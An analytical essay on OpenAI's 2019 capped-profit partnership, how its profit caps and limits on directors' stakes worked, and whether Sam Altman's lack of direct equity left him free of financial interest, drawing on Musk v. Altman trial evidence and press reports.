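# OpenAI's capped-profit structure and the case for a chief executive without equity

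## The 2019 company with capped returns under a nonprofit board

The founders of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, set it up in December 2015 as a charity for artificial intelligence research. In March 2019 they put a profit-making company underneath the charity to take money from investors. In November 2026, Deutscher (2026) reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, holds no direct equity, meaning no shares or partnership units in his own name. According to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, he told Vanity Fair in autumn 2026 that taking no stock had been a mistake. He said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment linked to Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run.

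We need the terms of the 2019 company to explain why the head of such a valuable company owned none of it. We also need them to judge whether his lack of equity protected the charity's mission, which is to see that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits everyone.

### A charity that needed billions

An American nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but no one owns it or holds shares in it. The people who control it may draw reasonable pay, but they must use any surplus for its stated purpose and may not divide it among themselves. This rule exists because donors can rarely check what became of their gifts, and the public gives up tax revenue on those gifts, so both need some assurance that the directors can't pocket the surplus. State attorneys general enforce the rule on the public's behalf.

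OpenAI's founding documents name the benefit of all humanity as its purpose and rule out "the private gain of any person", as *Not for Private Gain* (2025) notes. This open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees is advocacy against a later plan to restructure the company, but it quotes the documents at length. It also quotes Altman in 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

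The ban on private gain also prevents a charity from selling shares, which is how young technology companies normally raise money. It can still borrow or ask for donations. Fortune (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed at least $1 billion at the start, but according to the open letter, OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's expected costs were growing. OpenAI (2024) published internal emails from this period while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, who accuses the company of abandoning the charity he helped to fund. In 2017 its researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote that each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within a month or two. His request for the following year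 was small, at most $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for running costs, but he forecast that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board that February, told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI picked these emails to suit its case, but they show that both sides of the current dispute then expected the work to be very expensive.

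Fortune (2025) is surely right that Microsoft and OpenAI's other backers would not have given billions as charity. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk in January 2018 that the people he was talking to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Microsoft's behaviour fits that. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, found that Microsoft agreed in 2016 to what Altman described as a $50 million donation of computing, then balked in 2017 at a much larger request for the Dota work, which one executive called "a non-starter". Two years later it invested $1 billion. The prospect of a return wasn't the only thing that had changed, since Microsoft's technology chief had also become alarmed at how far ahead Google was.

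The other problem was staffing. Brockman wrote in the same email that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, and as a charity it had no stock to offer them.

An ordinary company would have solved both problems, and the founders came close to starting one in 2017. The talks failed when Musk asked for a majority of the shares and initial control. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and the others refused that too.

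### How OpenAI LP worked

OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP on March 11, 2019 as a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a for-profit and a nonprofit. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, testified in May 2026 that he had never seen such a structure before, according to GeekWire's report of the trial. But its legal form was an ordinary limited partnership ("LP"), which many investment funds use. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the profits. Limited partners can lose no more than they put in, and in exchange they leave the running of the business to the general partner.

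The general partner in OpenAI's partnership was the original charity, which the announcement calls OpenAI Nonprofit. The limited partners were the investors and employees. Most of the staff moved to the new partnership, which employed about 100 people, and the charity's board controlled it.

In a normal company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. A chief executive who disappoints investors will therefore eventually face pressure from the board. OpenAI LP's investors had no vote on management decisions, and the nonprofit board that controlled the company had a duty to serve the charity's purpose.

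The board could run OpenAI LP without asking Microsoft, but it needed Microsoft's approval for "Major Decisions", GeekWire found in the court documents. These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had supplied most of the capital, and Microsoft alone had supplied 85% of it. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the share had at one point reached 98%, and that Microsoft had never refused a request.

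The board's instructions came from the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Under the Charter, OpenAI owes its primary fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit) to humanity and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. It also commits to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. That commitment is hard to reconcile with the interests of anyone who has bought a share of the profits.

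Every OpenAI investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The documents opened with a notice in a big purple box. An investor who had signed would find it hard to complain later that the board had spent the profits on safety research. Altman went further in a 2022 text message to Musk, writing that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A text message is weak evidence of what a contract allows, but the 2019 announcement also mentions "reduced or zero payouts to investors" if OpenAI merged with another organisation to avoid a race.

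All of this gave the directors permission to put the mission first. Whether they would want to is a separate matter.

### The profit cap

The profit cap was the maximum that an investor or employee could receive from OpenAI LP. Anything above it belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance. For the first round of investors it was 100 times the investment, and the company expected to offer lower multiples as the risk fell.

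Take someone who put $10 million into the first round. At 100 times, the most that person could ever receive was $1 billion. Now suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the stake carried 1% of whatever OpenAI LP paid out. (The percentage is invented, and the real contracts were more complicated.) The investor would receive 1% of the total or $1 billion, whichever was smaller:

| Total paid out by OpenAI LP | 1% of the total | Investor receives | OpenAI Nonprofit receives from this stake | Investor's gain if the total rises by $1 |
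| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing | 1 cent |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | nothing | 1 cent |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | nothing |

Until total payouts reach $100 billion, each extra dollar paid out is worth a cent to the investor, just as it would be to a shareholder with 1% of an ordinary company. Beyond that point, the investor has reached the cap and receives nothing more, while the shareholder still receives a cent of each dollar.

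The cap was a sensible response to the founders' worry that one company's investors could capture too much of the wealth created by AGI. OpenAI said it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Altman remarked in 2020 that a company with AGI might capture all future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The cap settles who gets the money if one company becomes extremely rich, but it does much less to influence how people behave before then.

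How far off was the ceiling in practice? The best evidence concerns Microsoft, and it comes from a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a column for The Verge, quotes at length. The filing gives these terms:

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Multiple | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 | $12 billion |
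| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | about 7 | $92 billion |

Musk's lawyers are hardly neutral, but their numbers check out against a document from the other side. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same target. That is exactly what the three ceilings add up to. (Heath's column has a heading that puts the cap on the first billion at $500 billion. This looks like a mix-up with a figure that Scott passed on in November 2018, months before Microsoft invested.)

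The multiples fell, as OpenAI had said they would, but the cap in dollars rose because the investments grew faster than the multiples shrank. The 2023 terms also raised the cap by 20% a year, enough to double it in about four years. These increases were to start in 2025, according to the memo. Under the same agreement, according to the filing, OpenAI Nonprofit would receive only 2% of profits until the outside investors had collected their returns, valued at $261 billion in total.

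Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money by selling it cloud computing, and the cap did not apply to that income.

Capping a director's stake limits the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. If holding back a product for more safety testing would cost $1 billion in payouts, a director with the 1% stake from the example would lose $10 million by voting for the delay, exactly as an uncapped shareholder would, unless payouts had already passed $100 billion. The cap limits the size of the conflict because the director could never gain more than $1 billion from the company. But a director who had reached the cap would have a new interest in raising or abolishing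 it, as OpenAI did in 2025.

The 2019 terms limited how many directors could hold stakes and which directors could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. These limits applied to Altman because he sat on the board as well as running the company.

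## The limit on directors' stakes and why the chief executive took none

OpenAI announced two limits on its directors in March 2019. "Only a minority of board members are allowed to hold financial stakes" in OpenAI LP at one time, and "only board members without such stakes can vote on decisions" where the limited partners' interests and the charity's mission may conflict. OpenAI included every decision about payouts to investors and employees among these.

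The disinterested-majority rule requires that fewer than half of the directors hold stakes, so a board of eight could have up to three directors with stakes and a board of six up to two. Under the conflict-vote rule, a director with any stake, however small, would have to sit out a vote on payouts but could still vote on ordinary business.

Neither rule mentions the chief executive. Read literally, the rules cover only stakes in the partnership, not salaries or money a director receives through another fund or company.

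### Earlier plans for pay and control

Altman worried about this kind of conflict before OpenAI existed. In June 2015 he emailed Musk a plan for an AI lab. The email is among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would govern the lab. The researchers would have a large financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build", which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict. He meant a competitive salary plus shares in Y Combinator, whose value depended on many other startups, so a researcher who held back a dangerous system would lose almost no money.

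Altman also wanted to find someone to run the team, and wrote that this person "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

OpenAI did pay its first researchers roughly this way. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that the founding team's offer was a $275,000 salary and 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. Musk had complained to Altman in November 2015 that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", and had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. He may have meant that staff should profit from their own organisation's success, which is the reverse of Altman's reasoning. Or he may have feared that they would feel loyal to Y Combinator, since the same email objected to making the lab sound like a Y Combinator subsidiary. Within days, however, he proposed cash bonuses that staff could convert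 into shares of Y Combinator or of SpaceX, his rocket company, so he can't have objected very strongly to outside stock.

A September 2017 share table for the for-profit company that the founders nearly started gave Musk 51.20%, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, and employees the rest. Brockman and Sutskever drew it up, according to the email in which Musk's money manager forwarded it, so it doesn't prove that Altman asked for his share. That month Sutskever suggested a board with three seats for Musk and one for each of the others. Musk wanted four seats and planned to add independent directors later. At first, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would all have been both directors and shareholders, and Musk would have chosen the rest of the board.

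The end of those talks produced unusually direct evidence that the prospect of a stake can affect a founder's judgment. On September 20, 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They owned no shares at that point, but they explained that they hadn't pushed back sooner because they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

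In August 2018 Altman sent Musk the terms for investing in OpenAI LP and wrote that his "current thought" was to take no equity himself. He explained that he wasn't doing this for the money anyway and liked "the idea of being completely unconflicted". But he added that if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI, "then maybe I'd want equity then".

Very little of the 2015 plan survived into OpenAI LP. The Decoder, a German AI news site, points out that the new company's employees earned money through stakes in OpenAI itself, so their wealth now depended on what they built. The person running the team sat on the governing board. Only Altman's potential financial gain was still separate from the company's.

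### Altman's reasons, as he gave them

OpenAI did not mention Altman's lack of equity in the 2019 announcement. It listed him as a director and an employee, and presented the two rules on directors' stakes as part of putting the mission ahead of investors' returns. In a draft that Altman emailed to Musk five days earlier, the same passage opened with the aim of minimising "conflicts of interest with the mission".

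The subject came up more often after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. In May 2023, *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* listed five safeguards in OpenAI's structure. The fourth was that "the board remains majority independent" and independent directors held no equity.

A month later, an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference asked Altman about owning none of the company, which was then worth $27 billion. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports that he said he had "enough money" and still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, such as having an impact, an interesting life and a place in interesting conversations. He had wondered about taking a single share so that people would stop asking. Robison adds that he had at first taken no stake so that a majority of the board would be independent of the company. She also quotes Paul Graham,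 the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, who had explained the choice to The New York Times by saying that Altman probably had enough money and that "he likes power".

Altman gave his fullest explanation in May 2024, in the All-In podcast episode *In conversation with Sam Altman*. One of the hosts asked why the board hadn't granted him a large block of options. Altman said the original reason was the nonprofit's structure. He said having no equity was nice for his motivation, but mostly "our board needed to be a majority of disinterested directors", and he had been fine with that because he didn't need equity at the time.

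Altman's August 2018 email to Musk has a different emphasis. In the passage that The Verge quotes, he wrote about money and being free of conflict, and didn't mention a majority. The email is the better evidence of what he was thinking, since he wrote it when he made the decision, but it isn't perfect, because Musk had given OpenAI a great deal of money as a charity and Altman had good reason to sound selfless to him. The two accounts are compatible, as Altman could have wanted to avoid a conflict of interest and also known that the board limited how many directors could hold stakes.

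The word "independent" in the 2023 statements is a separate problem. An independent director is one without ties that could bias judgment, and a job at the company is normally such a tie, so a chief executive fails that test with or without shares. OpenAI's *Our structure*, its present account of the board, lists Altman separately from the ten independent directors. His decision to hold no equity therefore helped meet a commitment to a majority of independent directors only if "independent" meant "without equity". His word in 2024, "disinterested", fits the 2019 rule much better. The looser word is still in use, even among critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists a "majority-independent board" among the commitments of the old structure.

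### Does the rule lead to a chief executive without shares?

Altman has never spelled out the whole argument, but his 2024 answer needs something like this:

1. Directors with a stake in OpenAI LP should not choose between its investors and its mission.
2. A majority of the directors must therefore hold no stake.
3. The chief executive is a director.
4. Other directors on the staff hold stakes.
5. So the chief executive should hold none.

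The first premise, that owning shares gives a chief executive a reason to raise the company's value, is sound but limited. Venture capitalists agree that shares have this effect, which is why they like founders to own them. Andy Harrison, who runs the investment firm S32, told Fortune (2024) that "you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest", meaning aligned with the investors. At OpenAI, that incentive was undesirable whenever the mission required sacrificing profit.

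But equity is only one source of bias. Most of the "selfish" benefits that Altman listed in 2023 also grow with the company. A chief executive who enjoys influence and access has reason to dislike a decision that would make OpenAI smaller or slower, even if it costs him no money. The rules didn't address this kind of bias, and it's hard to see how they could have.

The second premise doesn't follow directly from the first. The conflict-vote rule already keeps directors with stakes out of decisions where investors' interests conflict with the mission, however many such directors there are, so limiting their number needs a separate reason.

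I think the best answer is about who controls the board's membership.

The bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Suppose five of eight directors held stakes. Only the other three could vote on payouts, but the five could first replace them with friendlier people, unless someone successfully argued that the replacement was itself a decision involving a conflict of interest. Requiring most directors to hold no stake prevents this. It also helps with decisions that affect profits but that nobody labels as conflicts, such as when to release a product.

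The third premise was a choice, because Altman could have run the company without a seat on the board, as he had suggested for the lab's manager in 2015. He could have held any stake in OpenAI LP that the board granted him without breaking either rule, and the board could still have dismissed him. He would have given up his vote, and the directors would have lost a colleague who knew the company well, though they could have invited him to their meetings.

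The fourth premise is true of Brockman. He testified in May 2026 that he received a significant stake when OpenAI created the for-profit company in 2019, according to the trial report *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that the stake is now worth almost $30 billion. The evidence for Sutskever is weaker. Celebrity Net Worth, a website that estimates famous people's fortunes, describes him as a large shareholder, which doesn't establish when he got his stake. But the company was created partly to offer OpenAI's researchers equity, so it would be odd if its chief scientist had received none.

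Either of them could have gone without a stake instead of Altman. Brockman would probably have been harder to persuade, since he had written in his journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Altman said he didn't need the money. That is a decent explanation of why he was the one to give up a stake, if somebody had to.

### Counting the seats

Whether one of the employees on the board had to go without a stake depends on the board's size. In March 2019 it had eight members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI LP. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. (The draft sent to Musk has Sue Yoon in place of Zilis, which doesn't change the total.) If Brockman and Sutskever held stakes, giving Altman one would have made three stakeholders out of eight directors, still a minority.

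Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, may or may not have counted as a director with a financial stake. OpenAI named his charitable foundation as one of its first investors, and a charity's returns don't belong to its founder, so on a strict reading he had no stake. But the draft named Hoffman himself as the investor, and in April 2018 Zilis, then working for Musk, had told Musk that the first round would probably be "largely Reid" money. If Hoffman counted, a stake for Altman would have meant that four of the eight directors held stakes, which was no longer a minority.

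By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six members. Fan and Nguyen, in an article for Harvard's law and technology journal, list them as Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Helen Toner. If Altman had held equity, he would have been the third director of the six with a stake, which would have broken the limit on directors' stakes.

The board was also small when Altman made his decision. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that D'Angelo was a potential fifth director. The table is based on the assumptions that the three staff members were among the five directors, that Brockman and Sutskever held or would hold stakes, and that no outside director did, except Hoffman where he is counted.

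| Board | Seats | Most stakes allowed | Stakes if Altman had one | Within the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned in spring 2018 | 5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| March 2019, not counting Hoffman | 8 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| March 2019, counting Hoffman | 8 | 3 | 4 | No |
| November 2023 | 6 | 2 | 3 | No |
| November 2023 with one more disinterested director | 7 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

If Sutskever in fact held nothing, every "No" in the table becomes a "Yes".

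Altman's explanation is therefore more plausible than it seems from the 2019 board alone. With five directors, which may well have been the number he had in mind in 2018, those on staff could not all have held stakes. With eight they could, but the departure of two disinterested directors would have put the board in breach. Since the limit applied "at one time", it had to hold after every resignation. Altman's lack of equity left room for the board to shrink, as it later did.

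This makes Altman's decision prudent but not necessary. He could have held a stake within the limit if the 2023 board had included one more disinterested director, or if the planned 2018 board had included two more. Finding two suitable people takes work, and the existing directors would have had to agree on them, but that is a small obstacle compared with a stake that could have been worth billions.

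### The vote that Altman kept

Going without a stake also let Altman vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, an advantage he didn't mention in any of these explanations. Under the conflict-vote rule, a stake would have barred him from those votes.

Because Altman held no stake, he was one of six directors on the eight-person board of 2019 who could vote on payouts, leaving aside Hoffman's foundation. On the board of November 2023 he was one of four, with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Suppose those three had been considering a cut in payouts to pay for safety research, and a simple majority of the eligible directors decided the matter. If Altman had held a stake, only those three would have voted, and any two could have passed the cut. Because he held none, the cut needed three votes out of four, and Altman and one other director could have blocked it.

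There is no evidence that Altman gave up equity in order to keep this vote. "Completely unconflicted" could mean that he wanted to avoid temptation, that he wanted to keep taking part in these decisions, or both. But the rule did affect the board's balance, because it let Altman, who raised money from Microsoft and other investors, help decide what the company owed them when their interests conflicted with the mission. The rule was based on the assumption that a director without a stake in the partnership had nothing to gain from the result, but Altman had a small indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

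## Whether a chief executive without shares is free of financial interest

Altman's interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator is small, but it means he does have a financial interest in the company. People who discuss his position tend to confuse four claims: that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, that he has no financial interest in it, that he is disinterested, and that he is independent. Hardly anyone disputes that he holds no direct equity. Having no financial interest is a much stronger claim, because a person can gain from a company's success through a fund, a supplier or the prospect of future pay. When Altman used the word "disinterested" in 2024, he seems to have meant that a director had no stake in OpenAI LP. "Independent" normally excludes anyone who works for the company.

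### Interests through Y Combinator and Sequoia

Altman was running Y Combinator when he co-founded OpenAI. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that he still has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Y Combinator owns part of OpenAI and Altman has a share in Y Combinator's holdings, so he gets slightly richer when OpenAI's value rises.

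Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote in December 2023 that Altman's statement "I have no equity in OpenAI" was "only half the truth" and that Altman should have disclosed the rest. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger who quotes Marcus, wondered whether Y Combinator's stake was by now worth billions. Even if it is, Altman's part may be small. If, to invent some percentages, Y Combinator owned 0.1% of OpenAI and Altman were entitled to 1% of that stake, then at a valuation of $1.25 trillion the stake would be worth $1.25 billion and Altman's part $12.5 million. That is a fortune to most people but little to someone with billions, and Altman calls his interest a "tiny sliver".

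OpenAI replies that it disclosed the interest itself. Its website describes a "small investment" by Y Combinator and calls this Altman's "only interest" in the company, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*. A deposition witness in Musk's lawsuit said the website had mentioned it "for as long as I can remember" but couldn't recall when the board first heard of it, according to Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*. This answers most of Marcus's complaint about disclosure, at least for people who looked at the website.

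The Sequoia interest is more awkward because the public didn't know about it until Altman told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had also held a little of OpenAI through a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm, and had since sold it. News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims* treats the disclosure as a contradiction. That is too strong if his earlier claims were about direct equity, because investors in a fund don't directly own the shares it holds. Once he had sold the Sequoia interest, OpenAI could also truthfully call the Y Combinator holding his only one, so whether that description ever misled anyone depends on when he sold.

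The 2019 rules, read literally, didn't cover either holding, and neither one probably swayed him. But both gave him a financial interest, even though it was true that he had no equity.

### The answer to the Senate

The difference caused trouble because of what Altman said at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the AI regulator he was proposing, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

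According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman in front of a jury three years later that he had informed the senators of his lack of equity but not of his indirect interest. The LessWrong post *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review of a former director's charges against Altman, gives two readings of the Senate exchange. On the charitable reading, Altman's words were true, the question was half a joke, and nobody gives a full account of their investments in the last few seconds of a senator's time. On the uncharitable reading, Altman must have expected a question about money, and he could have added a sentence about his other investments then or in writing afterwards. The post calls the evidence equivocal.

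Altman's written testimony for the same hearing had presented the independent directors' lack of equity as a safeguard, so he had thought about the subject beforehand. This slightly favours the uncharitable reading. But the holding he left out was small, and OpenAI described it on its own website, so the omission is weak evidence that he intended to deceive anybody.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The dispute over the OpenAI Startup Fund is more serious, because it concerns what Altman told his board. OpenAI launched the venture capital fund at the end of 2021 with $175 million from Microsoft and others. The fund has backed companies such as Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. As its general partner, Altman was the fund's legal owner. In most venture funds the general partner picks the investments and keeps a share of the profits, so a director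 who learned that Altman owned the fund would naturally assume he stood to make money from it.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who later voted to fire Altman, said in her deposition that the board learned by accident that he owned the fund. In the extracts that Heath published, she recalled that founders and investors at a dinner had asked Adam D'Angelo, another director, how the fund worked. He emailed the board and some executives to find out, and the replies mentioned Altman's ownership. The directors at first worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors, since OpenAI was contributing to the fund and lending engineers' time to startups whose profits might never reach those investors. They then worried that Altman hadn't told them about his ownership, when he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

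OpenAI said in February 2024 that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the OpenAI Startup Fund. It said that putting the fund in his name was a temporary arrangement, chosen because it had wanted to start quickly and this was the easiest way "due to our structure". Ian Hathaway, who had helped to manage the fund since 2021, took it over that spring, by which time its gross assets had grown to more than $325 million, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund*.

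Altman gave a more specific reason at the trial. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that he testified he never received any money from the fund. He said he held the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences". If so, he owned the fund because he had no shares, and owning it then made his directors doubt that he was free of financial interest. His account fits OpenAI's earlier one reasonably well, since the tax problem could be what OpenAI meant by "due to our structure". But the arrangement lasted more than two years, which is long for something described as "temporary".

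On the harshest reading, the fund gave Altman a financial interest in OpenAI, so he was not an independent director and the board lacked the independent majority that OpenAI advertised, even if the other directors knew about the fund. The LessWrong evaluation ends less decisively. It reports finding no public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI, only denials that he had equity. It also notes that OpenAI issued its own denial during an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, when a lie would have been very risky.

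The evaluation is more convincing about the money. Toner called Altman's ownership of the fund a financial stake, but a person can legally own a fund while contracts assign all its profits to others, and Altman has denied under oath that he received any. Even a share of the profits would have been an interest in the startups, not in OpenAI. It would have tempted him to be too generous with OpenAI's money and engineers. That is a conflict of interest, but it differs from wanting OpenAI's own value to rise.

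Toner has the better case on disclosure. The evaluation appeared before her deposition was public, and it left open the possibility that Altman had told the board things in private that he hadn't said in public. Her testimony describes a specific episode, and there are emails that could confirm or refute it. A board needs to know that its chief executive legally controls a $175 million fund that draws on the company's staff, whether or not he profits from it. The tax explanation accounts for why he held the role, but not for why the directors learned about it from a conversation at dinner.

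### A chief executive as an independent director

Toner seems to have used "independent" in two senses in her testimony. When she described the Startup Fund, she said that an independent director at OpenAI meant "one with no financial interest in OpenAI". A deposition witness quoted in Rude Vulture's article used the word in its ordinary sense, and "found it strange" that Altman counted as independent regardless of his Y Combinator stake, "given his position as CEO". The article doesn't name the witness, but it also quotes the witness on how the board learned about the Startup Fund, and those words match Toner's deposition almost exactly, so the witness was very probably Toner. She seems to have been reporting OpenAI's definition in one answer and criticising it in the other.

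Her criticism is sound by the usual standard. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, which the law firm Sidley (2024) summarises, a director is independent only if the board determines that he or she has no "material relationship" with the company, either directly or through another organisation in which the director is a partner, shareholder or officer. A chief executive has a material relationship with the company. OpenAI's shares weren't listed, so the rule didn't bind it, but this is roughly what an outsider would take "independent" to mean.

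By that standard, at most three of the six directors in November 2023 were independent: D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley. The harsh reading of the Startup Fund episode is therefore right that the board lacked an independent majority by then, but the fund was not the reason, since Altman's job was enough to keep him from counting as independent.

"Disinterested" needs a different test, because a person can be disinterested in one decision and not in the next. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI Nonprofit as a Delaware corporation, judges even independence by the decision at hand. Stock exchanges apply a yes-or-no test, but a Delaware court looks at the particular transaction and asks whether the director decided it on its merits (LexBlog, 2019). Altman could have been disinterested when deciding where to open an office but conflicted when deciding which power company to invest in.

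OpenAI's 2019 rules also differed from ordinary company law in what they treated as a conflict. A director in New York is self-interested if he or she would gain directly from a deal in a way that shareholders generally would not, according to Bloomberg Law's *Director Independence under New York Law*. A director whose shares rise along with everyone else's has no conflict under that test. OpenAI's rules were aimed at this shared gain. They left to other safeguards the more familiar problem of a director who owns part of a company on the other side of a deal.

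### Stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI

For Altman, the familiar problem was by far the larger one. At the trial, Molo showed the jury a list of his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). They included $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. These three alone total about $2.6 billion. Forbes estimates his fortune at $4 billion.

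The most troubling case is Helion. Altman put $375 million into it in 2021 and is its largest individual investor. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which wrote to him in May to ask how OpenAI handles conflicts of interest, cites a Wall Street Journal report that he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value, which was therefore less than $6 billion. If the $1.7 billion shown in court for his stake reflects that earlier value, Altman owned around 30% of Helion, and the deal would have raised his holding to about $10 billion on paper, a gain that few grants of OpenAI shares could have exceeded.

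Shivon Zilis, who was on OpenAI's board until 2023, testified that a possible deal with Helion had worried her. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had both invested in Helion, which had no product yet. She said the idea "felt super out of left field" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). According to the committee's letter, some employees were so uneasy about the proposed investment that they avoided the online channel set up to discuss it, fearing their messages would end up in court.

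Altman answered that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself from transactions where appropriate, leaving the companies' boards to decide. In his 2025 deposition he couldn't list all the companies he had invested in that did business with OpenAI, but said that OpenAI's "conflicts committee keeps track of all this". His answer is respectable, since many executives have outside investments and disclosure followed by recusal is the standard remedy.

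OpenAI's safeguards against Altman's conflicts of interest may have been inadequate. According to the Journal, Altman made the Helion proposal himself, and staff who know that their chief executive wants a deal may find it hard to judge it impartially, even if he then recuses himself. Brockman was poorly placed to judge such deals instead, since he held stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The conflicts committee that existed in 2025 is little evidence of how conflicts were handled in earlier years. The Journal also reported that the directors who fired Altman in 2023 had known so little about his investments that they couldn't tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. According to the letter, the new board set up an audit committee to review such conflicts but disclosed no details of it. The congressional committee was asking questions,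 however, and had made no finding of wrongdoing.

Toner said the earlier board had discussed conflicts of interest at length. But it considered a conflict unacceptable if it meant close involvement with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Involvement with a fusion company would clearly not meet that definition.

### The prospect of a grant

A chief executive can also have a financial interest in shares he has not yet received. In September 2024, when OpenAI was raising $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion and considering a new structure, reports emerged that it might give Altman 7% of the company, worth more than $10 billion. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, acknowledged in a statement that the board had discussed equity for Altman but said it had made no decision (Fortune, 2024). Altman told employees that talk of a "giant equity stake" was "just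 not true", according to CNBC's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there’s no plan for him to receive*. Both statements could be true, since the board could have discussed a grant without planning a giant one.

If Altman had thought he had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the 7%, that chance would have been worth about $1 billion to him at that valuation, and another $70 million for every $10 billion added to OpenAI's value. His financial position would have been much like that of someone who owned 0.7% of the company outright. He would also have had a reason to favour a structure that let the board make such a grant, and to stay on good terms with the people who would decide on it.

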